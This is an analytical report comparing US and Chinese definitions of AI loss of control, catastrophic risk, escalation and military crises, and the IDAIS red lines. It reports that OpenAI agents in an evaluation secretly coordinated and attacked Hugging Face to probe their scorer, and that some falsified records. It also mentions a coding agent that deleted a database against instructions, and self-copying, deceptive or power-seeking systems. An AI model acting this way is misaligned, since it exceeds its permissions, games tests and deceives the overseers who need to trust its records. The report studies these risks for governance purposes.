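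Li quotes the framework's most dramatic passage, in which an AI system's intelligence makes a sudden leap and the system then acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The Chinese text is more tentative than the English one. It says such a leap cannot be ruled out (不排除), where the English has "may", and it puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks in the heading. It also uses 脱离人类控制 ("to break away from human control") there instead of 失控. The English edition translates this phrase as "loss of human control", so English readers cannot tell it from 失控.

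This passage doesn't fit the definition well. Li presents the definition as a synthesis of the framework and the word's general meaning, but the hospital's ordering system meets the definition without any leap in intelligence. Readers would think the Chinese threshold was extremely high if they knew only the passage, and extremely low if they knew only the definition.

### Behaviour, weapons and the law of armed groups

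Li adds two narrower senses under the general definition. "Behavioral loss of control" comes from a 2025 Chinese white paper on AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. It occurs when an agent leaves its preset course, with unpredictable physical consequences. The white paper gives three possible reasons: the agent's formal goal does not match what people wanted, it mismanages its resources, or its behaviour drifts as it evolves. A delivery robot that swerves into traffic would qualify. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions. That case arguably would not qualify, because the damage was not physical, but it would still meet Li's general definition.

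The other narrow sense, which Li takes from the framework, is losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Developers train their models on very broad collections of text, which include the basic theory behind such weapons. Many models can also look up outside documents while they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If developers do not manage this properly, extremists could learn how to design, make and use the weapons, and existing controls on them would stop working. This can happen even when the model does exactly what its user asks.

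Most English-speaking specialists would call that misuse. Sheehan and Singer do so when they summarise this part of the framework, and they treat loss of human control over AI as a separate subject. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin 2025) likewise describes the weapons risk as intentional, and gives sudden and gradual loss of control their own categories. Chinese has a word for misuse, 滥用, which Li uses further down the page in a recommendation about the same kinds of weapons, so a gap in vocabulary does not explain why the two ideas are combined. The drafters may have been thinking of a government's control over dangerous things in general, whether machines or knowledge.

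The difference would matter in an emergency. An American who heard that China had "lost control" of an AI system with knowledge of biological weapons would probably start looking for a system to isolate, even if the actual danger was terrorists using an ordinary chatbot that followed their instructions.

Li's measures against loss of control also include "safety guardrails", which filter a model's inputs and outputs to keep the content controllable, compliant and safe. Read literally, Li's definition also counts a chatbot that produces forbidden political content as a case of loss of control, because the chatbot has failed to do what its makers intended. The entry makes no exception for such cases, though nothing in it suggests that Li meant to include them.

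The last part of the entry comes from Li's own field, the law of war. International courts have developed two tests for whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. The International Court of Justice used "effective control" in Nicaragua's case against the United States in 1986. As Li explains it, this test requires proof that the state directly ordered the acts in question. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred "overall control" in 1999, which requires only that the state support the group, for instance with money, training or equipment, and help organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Li suggests that one could apply both tests by analogy, replacing the armed group with an "AI system".

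Li does not recommend one test over the other, and they would give very different results. A developer trains an AI agent, equips it and plans its tasks, so the developer would nearly always have overall control. But developers rarely order each step an agent takes, so under the effective-control test most agents would be out of control as soon as they started work. The analogy also shifts the question from control to responsibility, because courts use these tests to decide who is responsible for an act, and a state can be responsible for something it cannot stop. Responsibility may be the more urgent question for the two governments. A government that reports a loss of control presumably hopes to show that it did not intend the damage, but under the overall-control test it could still be responsible.

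### Five cases

An incident in July 2026 tested all these definitions. OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and intended each agent to work alone. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how OpenAI's software scored the test. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined in anyway. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. According to OpenAI, the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that date.

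The table applies the two entries to this break-in and to four invented cases.

| Case | Loss of control under the American entry? | Loss of control under the Chinese entry? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty system does the wrong thing, and staff can switch it off | No | Yes: it fails to meet its intended objectives |
| An obedient model gives extremists knowledge of weapons | No | Yes in the narrow sense about weapons; under the general definition, only if its developers meant it to refuse |
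| A model copies itself to computers that its developers cannot reach | Yes | Yes |
| A system does what people intended, but nobody can oversee it | Yes if nobody can redirect it either; otherwise unclear | Yes: nobody exercises effective oversight |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Disputable | Yes: the agents were not doing what OpenAI intended |

The self-copying model is the only case that both sides clearly call loss of control, and the IDAIS scientists also made self-copying a red line. Most people would think of this case first, which may be why two teams could discuss loss of control for a long time without noticing how much their definitions differed.

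Li's definition gives an odder result for a system that works well without oversight. For example, software might balance an electricity grid with thousands of adjustments a second. The lights stay on, but no engineer can follow what the software does or check it in time to intervene. Li's definition counts this as a loss of control even though nothing has gone wrong. Much depends on what "effective" oversight means, which neither entry settles. Checking the results every evening might be enough, in which case this system and much existing automation are under effective oversight, but hardly any fast system would be if engineers had to follow its decisions as it made them.

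The break-in is hard to classify under the American entry because of the word "unable". For several days nobody at OpenAI kept the agents to their tasks, but failing to monitor them is different from being unable to. METR could later reconstruct most of what had happened from the agents' messages and from records of their actions and reasoning, so the material for oversight existed. But about 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small tests, which the agents seem to have aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but larger ones of the same kind would leave an overseer with a false record. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do, and that laboratories cannot contain or control what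 they cannot see.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. By the panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. The word "reliably" makes this definition easier to meet, much as "effective" does in the Chinese entry. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three risk factors had all been present in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not call the incident a loss of control in its announcement. It also said that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity.

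Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that talk of "loss of control" presents a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and draws attention away from its liability. If they are right, OpenAI was able to oversee its agents but didn't, so the American definition does not apply. The Chinese definition would still apply, because its condition about objectives holds regardless of who was at fault. A government could use either text to support blaming a company or shielding one.

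Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the panel's findings on the day they came out, but its report gives little indication of how Chinese officials would classify the break-in. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) repeats the warning that people may not be able to keep agents under control, without using the term "loss of control" or including the panel's definition of it.

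### A higher threshold

Scientists who write for governments have often defined loss of control much more narrowly. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control", and that regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The report expressly distinguishes this from present-day systems sometimes acting against the intentions of developers or users, which the Chinese condition about objectives includes.

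The report also sets aside passive loss of control, where people rely so heavily on AI that they no longer really decide things themselves, and concentrates on systems that actively undermine oversight. The electricity grid would therefore fall outside its discussion. Of the five cases in the table, only the self-copying model would clearly qualify, provided the copies were very hard to remove. The break-in would not, since Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow a loss of control. The events of July do not contradict that conclusion under the report's definition.

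The wording of this definition has changed slightly. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Stix and colleagues had asked whether that phrase covered a case in which recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition's wording does cover such a case.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a broader definition than the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues argue that by this standard, people may already be losing some control whenever a model cheats on a test. The Chinese entry is broader still, while the American entry falls between the European code and the safety report. The two glossaries therefore differ no more than experts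 who write in English differ among themselves. An American official who learned the term from the safety report could misunderstand a colleague from Brookings.

### Would grades work better than one threshold?

Stix and colleagues proposed grades because they thought the lack of a usable definition would lead people to cry wolf over minor events and to miss early warnings of serious ones. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then sorted such events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). There are three grades:

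- **Deviation:** the event causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** it causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control:** the event is as severe and permanent as can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in economic damage. They based the figure on a 2011 exercise in which the US government listed the events that could threaten the whole nation. The exercise included cyberattacks on data that cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

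Using the word "deviation" could help the Americans and the Chinese argue less about the label. One side calls the incident with the hospital's ordering system a loss of control and the other calls it a malfunction, but both could accept that it was a deviation. The word also suits the Chinese text, which describes behavioral loss of control as an agent deviating from its preset course. If a report of 失控 (loss of control) came with the lowest grade attached, an American reader would know that the incident was minor.

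The scheme has weaknesses that matter more here than in its original use. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so in practice the two are one scale. The scheme therefore cannot properly place the self-copying model. If the copies sit inactive on distant servers, they have caused almost no economic damage, but nobody can get rid of them. The damage estimate puts them in the lowest grade, although this is the one case that both glossaries clearly cover.

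The scale is also logarithmic. A scenario's score is 100 × log(cost) ÷ log($550 trillion), where $550 trillion stands for the end of humanity, so $1.4 billion scores 62 even though it is only about one part in 390,000 of the maximum. All 12 scenarios cost $30 billion or more, so there is no worked example of a deviation, the lowest grade. That is the grade where the glossaries disagree most and where the break-in would probably belong. The obedient model that helps extremists doesn't fit naturally into any grade, because Stix and colleagues considered misalignment and malfunction as triggers but not misuse.

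Damage is a poor guide in the first hours of an emergency, in any case, because nobody knows yet what it will be. A Chinese official might also ask why a figure from the American homeland security bureaucracy should decide how serious an event in Shenzhen was. (Stix and colleagues do warn that none of their boundaries is exact.)

Gruetzemacher's scheme links grades of loss of control to responses. It adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. It then divides the extremely costly cases into accidental ones, for example where many systems interact too fast for people to step in, and adversarial ones, where a system works against human control. Automatic circuit breakers suit accidents, because breaking the connection between the systems stops the trouble.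 An adversary adapts, so people need a series of increasingly strong measures. The scheme then sets out three classes of severity, with responses that range from closer monitoring and isolation, through shutting down networks, to cutting off power and other vital infrastructure.

Both governments would find parts of this familiar, since the Chinese framework also recommends circuit breakers. The other side would also learn more from a class that implied a response than from a sum of money. But because Gruetzemacher starts from such a high threshold, the scheme was not designed for a faulty system that staff can switch off, which is the case on which the American and Chinese entries differ.

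Chinese regulators already have their own system for grading AI risk. Framework 2.0 grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and at what scale, and ten days after its release TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for such grades. These grades describe how risky a system is before any incident occurs. An official could not use them to explain how severe an ongoing incident was, and might confuse them with grades that measure severity.

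A more promising scale would measure how much control people still have. The Chinese text already contains a similar idea, since Li's entry ends with a diagram that plots the level of control against risk and marks "absolute control" and "loss of control". Barrett and colleagues also describe how a system of control can degrade gradually before it fails. The scale could consist of four questions drawn from the definitions. Is the system doing what people intended? Can they see what it is doing? Can they stop it? If they can't, do they know how to regain control? For the hospital's ordering system, the answers to the first three are no, yes and yes, so the fourth does not apply. For the self-copying model, all four answers are probably no. Misuse needs a separate question about whether a person is directing the system to do harm.

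Officials could exchange these answers without agreeing on what to call the event, and could update them every hour. The answers would still depend on how well a company or government knows its own systems, and on whether it is willing to admit a bad answer. OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, so a confident yes to the question about seeing what a system is doing may be unreliable.

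## Catastrophic risk, escalation and AI-driven military crisis

An official who reports an AI emergency has to say how much harm it might do and whether anyone intended it. Six of the nine risk terms that Brookings defined in March 2025 serve this purpose. The Chinese team published its own definitions of the nine terms the same month, as *人工智能风险相关术语研究（一）*. The Tsinghua CISS announcement gives only the number of terms and a link to a separate file, which was not available for comparison. The Chinese views below therefore come from individual experts, not from the team's definitions.

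### Catastrophic and existential risk

Brookings defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or that would immediately, but not necessarily permanently, make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It defines existential risk using the same percentages, applied to the whole world.

California also uses the term "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, its law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026. The law sets a far lower threshold and applies it to a single incident in which a model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

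| Term | People harmed | Other damage that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| Catastrophic risk, Brookings, for the United States (about 340 million people) | 68 million | Half of US infrastructure or livable environment unusable |
| Catastrophic risk, Brookings, for China (about 1.4 billion) | 280 million | Half of China's |
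| Existential risk, Brookings (about 8.3 billion) | 1.7 billion | Half of the world's |

The Brookings figure for the United States is more than a million times California's. If an American company warned of a "catastrophic risk" in the Californian sense, it might mean 51 casualties, but a Chinese official using the Brookings glossary would think of tens of millions.

Percentages also give odd results for countries of different sizes. An event that permanently injured 100 million people would be catastrophic in the United States but not in China. One that injured 60 million Americans and 270 million Chinese would be catastrophic in neither country and would fall well short of existential, because it injured only 4% of humanity.

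The infrastructure condition is much easier to meet because it has no minimum duration. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, and power did not fully return until the next morning. If infrastructure without power counts as unusable, that blackout was arguably a catastrophe in the Brookings sense, although the great majority of people were unharmed. An AI-enabled cyberattack with the same effect would also qualify, even though a chemical attack that killed a million Americans would not.

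Brookings cites *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about American defence planning in the 1960s, as its source for the percentages. The Pentagon then used almost the same figures (20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry) for the damage the United States had to be able to inflict to deter a nuclear attack. They are a reasonable measure for nuclear war, but it is less clear why they should apply to an AI accident, and the glossary doesn't explain the choice.

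"Existential" differs even more from its usual meaning. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, though they note that scholars still debate the definition and any numerical thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) more broadly covers any catastrophe that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential". Extinction is one example, and philosophers often give a permanent worldwide dictatorship as another, even if it killed nobody.

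Under the Brookings definition, a pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be existential, although 6.6 billion people would be left to rebuild. A day-long failure of half the world's infrastructure would also be existential. The dictatorship might not be, unless living under it counts as permanent harm. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND report that followed a 2022 act of Congress, used "existential" only for human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for events that seriously set back civilisation. Brookings in effect uses "existential" for what RAND calls global catastrophic risk. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) had already warned that confusion over how to define and rank severe AI hazards could make policymakers' work harder.

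Dong Ting, the CISS fellow who worked on the glossary, objects to the word on political grounds. In a September 2025 commentary for Tsinghua CISS, Dong wrote that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. A Chinese official who shares this view might take a warning of existential risk partly as a claim to American leadership, whatever number accompanied it.

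### Escalation and strategic stability

Both American entries on escalation describe military activity that grows in intensity or scope and either crosses a threshold or provokes a response that does. Only one participant needs to consider the threshold significant, so a state can escalate by crossing a line it did not know existed. Escalation can be intentional or unintentional. It is unintentional if the state did not mean to cross the threshold or did not foresee that its actions would.

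Strategists often divide unintentional escalation into two types, inadvertent and accidental. In inadvertent escalation, a government acts as planned but misjudges how the other side will see it, for example by sending a patrol into waters that the other side privately considers off limits. In accidental escalation, something happens that the government never planned, such as a missile launching because of a malfunction. The Brookings entry covers both types, which makes it easier to apply, but they need different remedies. A government can address the first by learning where its rival's thresholds are, while the second requires repairing the faulty missile.

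The same chain of events can also fit both labels. If a patrol provokes the other side into deliberately firing a warning shot, the escalation is unintentional for the country that sent the patrol and intentional for the country that fired. A country that reported "unintentional escalation" in a message would have to specify whose intention it meant.

Brookings defines strategic stability as "an impermanent condition under which neither actor has a rational incentive" to be the first to use military force against the other. This covers all military force, whereas specialists often use the term only for nuclear weapons. If one side could profit from seizing a disputed reef, there would be no strategic stability under this definition, even if nuclear war were no more likely.

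The American definition of strategic stability, from Brookings, is narrow in one respect, because it does not mention arms races. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, writing in a journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies in 2025, divide strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. They argue that American military AI damages the first by making pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation more likely, and the second by setting off an AI arms race, making the technology harder to control and arsenals less transparent. So if the United States expanded its AI weapons programme when neither country had any reason to attack, Ding and Jiang could say that it was undermining strategic stability, and an American could use the glossary to reply that stability was intact.

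The two sides agree more about what happens in a crisis. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University worries that AI-enabled reconnaissance could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to "use it or lose it", which is the kind of incentive the American definition describes.

### Two ways for a crisis to be out of control

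The entry for "out of control AI-powered military crisis" has two parts, and either is enough:

- The design or the technical failure of an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop or contain quickly, or at all.
- A government uses such an asset, intentionally, by accident or without authorisation, and governments have low confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate matters, or whether the other side's escalation is intentional.

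The first part is about machines and fits the scenario that the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* describes, in which AI systems trigger rapid, uncontrolled escalation. Because the entry mentions design as well as failure, it also covers escalation without a malfunction. For example, two air-defence systems could each respond to the other as their engineers intended, but faster than anyone could intervene.

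The second part concerns how well governments can judge each other's intentions and reactions, so it can apply even when every machine works properly and remains under human control. Suppose an air force sends AI-guided jets along a neighbour's coast during a tense week. The jets follow their route, and their commanders can watch them and recall them at any time, so this would not be a loss of control under either glossary. But it would be an out-of-control crisis under the second part, because the neighbour cannot tell whether the flight is a rehearsal for an attack, and the air force cannot tell whether sending the jets again tomorrow would provoke one. The same situation with crewed jets would meet every condition except "AI-powered".

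Information alone could therefore end a crisis of the second kind. If the two governments explained their actions and believed each other, their confidence would return and the definition would no longer apply, even if the jets were still in the air. A phone call cannot stop a chain reaction between machines, but it may help people coordinate a shutdown.

AI can make this confidence harder to keep. Xiao Qian argues in the same CISS report that as systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. A government's own AI systems can also mislead it. Several armed forces now use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders, and Global Challenges Foundation (2025) warns that this makes misperception more likely because such systems can fail, encounter situations they cannot handle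 or be hacked.

A more serious flaw is that the second part of the definition covers only governments that doubt their own conclusions. It leaves out a government that is certain of a false conclusion, even though that government may be about to retaliate for an attack that never took place. Dong Ting describes how this can happen when trust is low, because people assume the worst about anything unclear and AI "collapses the time between suspicion and conviction". The definition would work better if it also covered governments that misread each other without realizing it.

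Both parts of the definition cover only military assets. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were civilian, and similar agents that shut down a foreign power grid would not meet the definition, even if the two governments badly misread the attack. Chinese official usage may be closer to the first part. The English version of the defence ministry's March 2026 statement, published by Tencent News, translates 失控 as "technological runaway", which fits a chain reaction between machines but not two governments' doubts about each other.

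### A drone crosses a boundary

In a hypothetical case, one country's unarmed surveillance drone, which uses AI to steer and to choose what to photograph, crosses into airspace that the other country defends. Neither government knows whether anyone ordered it to cross.

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, a member of the American delegation to the Brookings–CISS dialogue, divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The cause belongs to the initiation phase, but other countries observe only the action, and actions with very different causes can look the same on a radar screen.

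| Cause | Intentional escalation? | Out-of-control crisis, second part? |
|---|---|---|
| A senior commander ordered the crossing | Yes, if the government meant to cross a line that matters to the other side | Yes |
| A local officer ordered it without authority | Unclear: the officer meant it but the government did not | Yes |
| The navigation software failed | No | Probably: the government used the drone, though it did not choose the crossing |
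| The other country jammed the drone's satellite signals | Not by the drone's owner | Probably, for the same reason |

The terms for escalation are useless on the night of the incident because they classify events by intention, which nobody knows at that point. The two governments could agree only that an escalation has occurred, and only if one of them considers the boundary significant. The second part of the crisis definition is more useful because it applies in much the same way to all four possible causes, so officials could use it before they found out which was the true one.

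Even so, the definition omits an important case, in which a government is unsure whether its own forces gave an order, as the owner is here. It covers a government's doubts about the other side's intentions and about the effects of its own actions. A government unsure about its own orders might well hesitate to admit it, because that would suggest it had lost track of its own armed forces.

Colin Kahl, in a reply published with Sisson's proposal, points out that it is extremely hard to tell from outside whether a drone contains AI. The country whose airspace the drone entered would therefore have to take the owner's word that it was AI-powered, and an owner who wanted an excuse could blame an algorithm for a flight that a general had ordered.

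The other terms add little. A lone drone gives either side little rational incentive for war, unless the defenders think it is looking for their nuclear missiles. "Catastrophic risk" could apply to almost anything, because the Brookings entry sets no minimum probability and any clash between two nuclear powers has some chance of ending in disaster. SB 53, by contrast, covers only a risk that is "foreseeable and material". The two legal tests that Li Qiang borrowed for the Chinese entry on loss of control treat responsibility differently. "Effective control" requires proof of a direct order, so nobody can apply it yet, while under "overall control" the owner is probably responsible whichever explanation is true.

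Qi Haotian's proposal for a crisis channel avoids most of these labels. Qi would use the channel only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". The drone's owner could probably say within minutes whether its other drones were behaving normally, long before it knew who, if anyone, gave the order.

### Ranking the causes

Sisson's proposal and the replies to it show how members of the two delegations use this vocabulary. Sisson wrote the main argument, and Kahl, Sun Chenghao of CISS and Xiao Qian each replied separately, so the publication isn't an agreed text.

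Sisson lists seven general causes of a crisis. Three are technical failures: an error in the AI model that people can identify, an error that they cannot, and a signal distorted by natural causes. The other four are government uses of AI: intentional disruption of something's function, intentional destruction of it, and the accidental or unauthorized version of each. The drone also shows a weakness in this list. The most obvious explanation for its flight is that a commander ordered it across the boundary to take photographs. That would not have disrupted or destroyed anything, so it does not fit easily under any of the seven causes.

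Governments cannot deal with every cause at once, and Sisson suggests three ways to decide which to address first. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which each type of system might cause one, or begin with the systems closest to military use. Sisson admits all three are imperfect. There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, nobody can foresee every scenario, and forecasts of when a technology will be ready need constant revision.

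The order of risks depends on how governments rank them. A stray patrol drone probably ranks above an AI error in a nuclear warning system if they count scenarios or look at what is already in service, but the warning error ranks higher if they consider only the possible harm. Multiplying harm by likelihood does not settle the order. Even if the warning error would be 10,000 times as harmful, it would rank lower if it were more than 10,000 times less likely, and nobody has the data to tell whether it is.

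Sun agrees that the probabilities cannot yet be calculated, because there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Sun considers the third method the most workable, but would combine it with monitoring newer technologies, which might come into use suddenly. Kahl wants the two countries to agree on a taxonomy of failures and incidents, and to define what counts as intentional, accidental or unauthorised. He also proposes that a human must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. If both countries followed this rule, a shot from a drone would point to either an order or a serious malfunction, and the defenders would have one less explanation to consider.

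Even an agreed method might produce two different lists. In a 2025 article in a Chinese journal of international politics, Qi Haotian classifies AI risks by their level and by how easily people can identify them. Technical faults tend to be easy to identify, while complex interactions and indirect long-term effects are not. Qi adds that actors judge the level of the same risk differently, so some are more willing than others to cooperate and take precautions. Xiao doubts that technical methods can achieve much until the two governments rebuild some basic trust, though she thinks a ranking of risks is a good subject to start with. She also lists "existential risks" among the topics they need to discuss, so not everyone at CISS shares Dong's suspicion of the phrase.

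Sun and Xiao also both call for "red lines", but they mean different things by the term. Sun means military uses of AI that the major powers would agree to ban, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on, which they would set aside so that they could work together on the rest.

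## Red lines in the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unlike a definition, which people can apply differently without consequence, a red line forbids something, so anyone who says an AI system has crossed one is also saying that somebody must act. CHAI reported that at the first IDAIS meeting, in 2023, the scientists wanted any crossing to require the "immediate termination" of the system and all its copies.

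People need to know what a prohibition covers before they can apply it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Everybody agrees that the rule bans cars, but it is unclear whether it also bans bicycles or toy cars. IDAIS participants all sign the same text, so a disagreement about how its red lines apply to a borderline case stays hidden until such a case arises.

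### The five Beijing lines

The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the list that later statements refer back to. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines, which the signatories called non-exhaustive. There were 24 of them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying. The names in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two Chinese developers of AI models, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. (An Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, signed the next two statements.)

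Three of the red lines prohibit a system from being "able" to copy or improve itself, carry out cyberattacks, or deceive its makers. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, and the one on weapons concerns what it helps people do. A laboratory can test for an ability before it releases a model, but it can only estimate how likely the model is to take an action it hasn't yet taken.

Under the red line on replication and improvement, a system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies as well as new systems with similar or greater abilities. "Able" is hard to apply because people approve particular acts, whereas an ability persists, and a system that can copy itself when an engineer asks can probably also do so when nobody asks. One laboratory might therefore check whether its model has the skill, while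 another might check whether it has the opportunity and see no problem as long as the model's computer is locked down. "Explicit" is also unclear. Many AI agents now divide large tasks among helpers, each of which is another running instance of the same model. If a developer turned this feature on for all customers months ago, it is unclear whether a human has explicitly approved a copy that an agent starts today.

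The scope of the red line on power seeking depends almost entirely on how "unduly" is read. The signatories could hardly have banned every increase in a system's power and influence, since an agent that obtains a password or rents an extra server gains a little of both. Suppose an agent that maintains a company's computers gives itself administrator rights, repairs a fault and then removes the rights. A laboratory that reads "unduly" as "more than the task requires" would accept this, because the repair required those rights, but one that reads it as "without permission" would not, because nobody had granted them.

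The red line on weapons forbids systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", but it doesn't specify the baseline for a substantial increase. A model may add a lot to what a novice could learn in a library, less to what the same novice could get from last year's free models, and almost nothing to what a trained virologist knows. There is also no agreed way to measure the increase. If a model raised an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 3%, one laboratory could report that the chance had tripled and another that it had risen by two percentage points. The word "actors" also includes governments, and the United States and China both employ people to design nuclear weapons. Read literally, the line would keep capable AI out of those weapons laboratories, which is probably more than any signatory intended. The line also refers to the conventions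 on biological and chemical weapons, and is the only one in the list that relies on treaties both governments have already accepted.

The line on cyberattacks covers systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The wording doesn't specify how little human involvement makes an attack autonomous. A person might approve each step, or only choose the target. It also sets no figure for serious losses. California's threshold for a catastrophic risk includes $1 billion in property damage, but $1 million would be serious for a small hospital. Losses also depend on the victim, so the same model could cross the line when attacking a bank with old software but not one that installs its updates. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 acted autonomously, yet two laboratories could still disagree about whether the harm was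 serious enough. Because the line forbids an ability, it also covers models that companies use to attack their own networks and find vulnerabilities before others do.

The line on deception is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that lies to customers about refunds. "Consistently" suggests that one successful lie is not enough, but six in ten might be. The line doesn't mention intent, so a model that has hidden nothing has arguably still caused a misunderstanding if engineers test it badly and conclude that it is harmless. The line is also hard to test for, because testers catch only the models that are poor at deceiving them.

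The signatories knew the wording was unfinished and asked for methods to "operationalize" the lines before there was a meaningful risk of crossing one. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who should show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. This helps in doubtful cases, because a laboratory that cannot show this should hold the model back. But the laboratory has to convince a regulator, and American and Chinese regulators could interpret "substantially" differently. The signatories also wanted countries to make access to global markets depend on an international audit, and auditors would need a single interpretation of each line.

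### From Beijing to London

The Venice meeting of September 2024 dealt mainly with what governments should do before a system reaches a red line. Its signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may cross a line or come close. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to make a "safety case", an engineering term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. National authorities would also agree on registering models, reporting incidents and planning for emergencies, and an international body would bring the authorities together. Setting the thresholds depends on knowing where the red lines are, and the signatories admitted that they needed more scientific consensus on that.

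Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) printed the Venice statement in the original English together with the official Chinese version. The Chinese version conveys the red lines well. 逾越红线 means "to cross a red line", and both versions explain an early-warning threshold in the same way. The terms for what developers must do about the lines are less clear in Chinese. The translators used three expressions for "safety case": 论证 (an argument or demonstration), 安全案例 (a literal rendering, though 案例 usually means an example or case study) and 安全报告 (a safety report). A Chinese reader may not realise that these are the same thing, and "report" suggests a document a company files rather than an argument that has to persuade. "Tripwires" become "early-warning trigger points" in one place and an "early-warning mechanism" in another, which makes them hard to distinguish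 from the early-warning thresholds.

The English and Chinese summaries differ in two ways that affect what developers and states would have to do. In the English summary, developers must make their safety case before they deploy a model above the threshold, whereas the corresponding Chinese sentence doesn't mention deployment. The English summary also includes a proposal for research on checking safety claims made by developers "and potentially other states", while the Chinese omits "potentially". A reader of the Chinese summary would therefore expect a looser deadline for companies and firmer checks on governments. Both differences are probably slips, since later passages of the Chinese text are closer to the English.

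A sentence from the Beijing statement, which IDAIS displays in both languages, has a subtler mismatch. In the English version, scientific and governmental "coordination" helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, but the Chinese version uses 合作, "cooperation". Enemies can coordinate without cooperating, for example by agreeing which side of a strait each navy will keep to.

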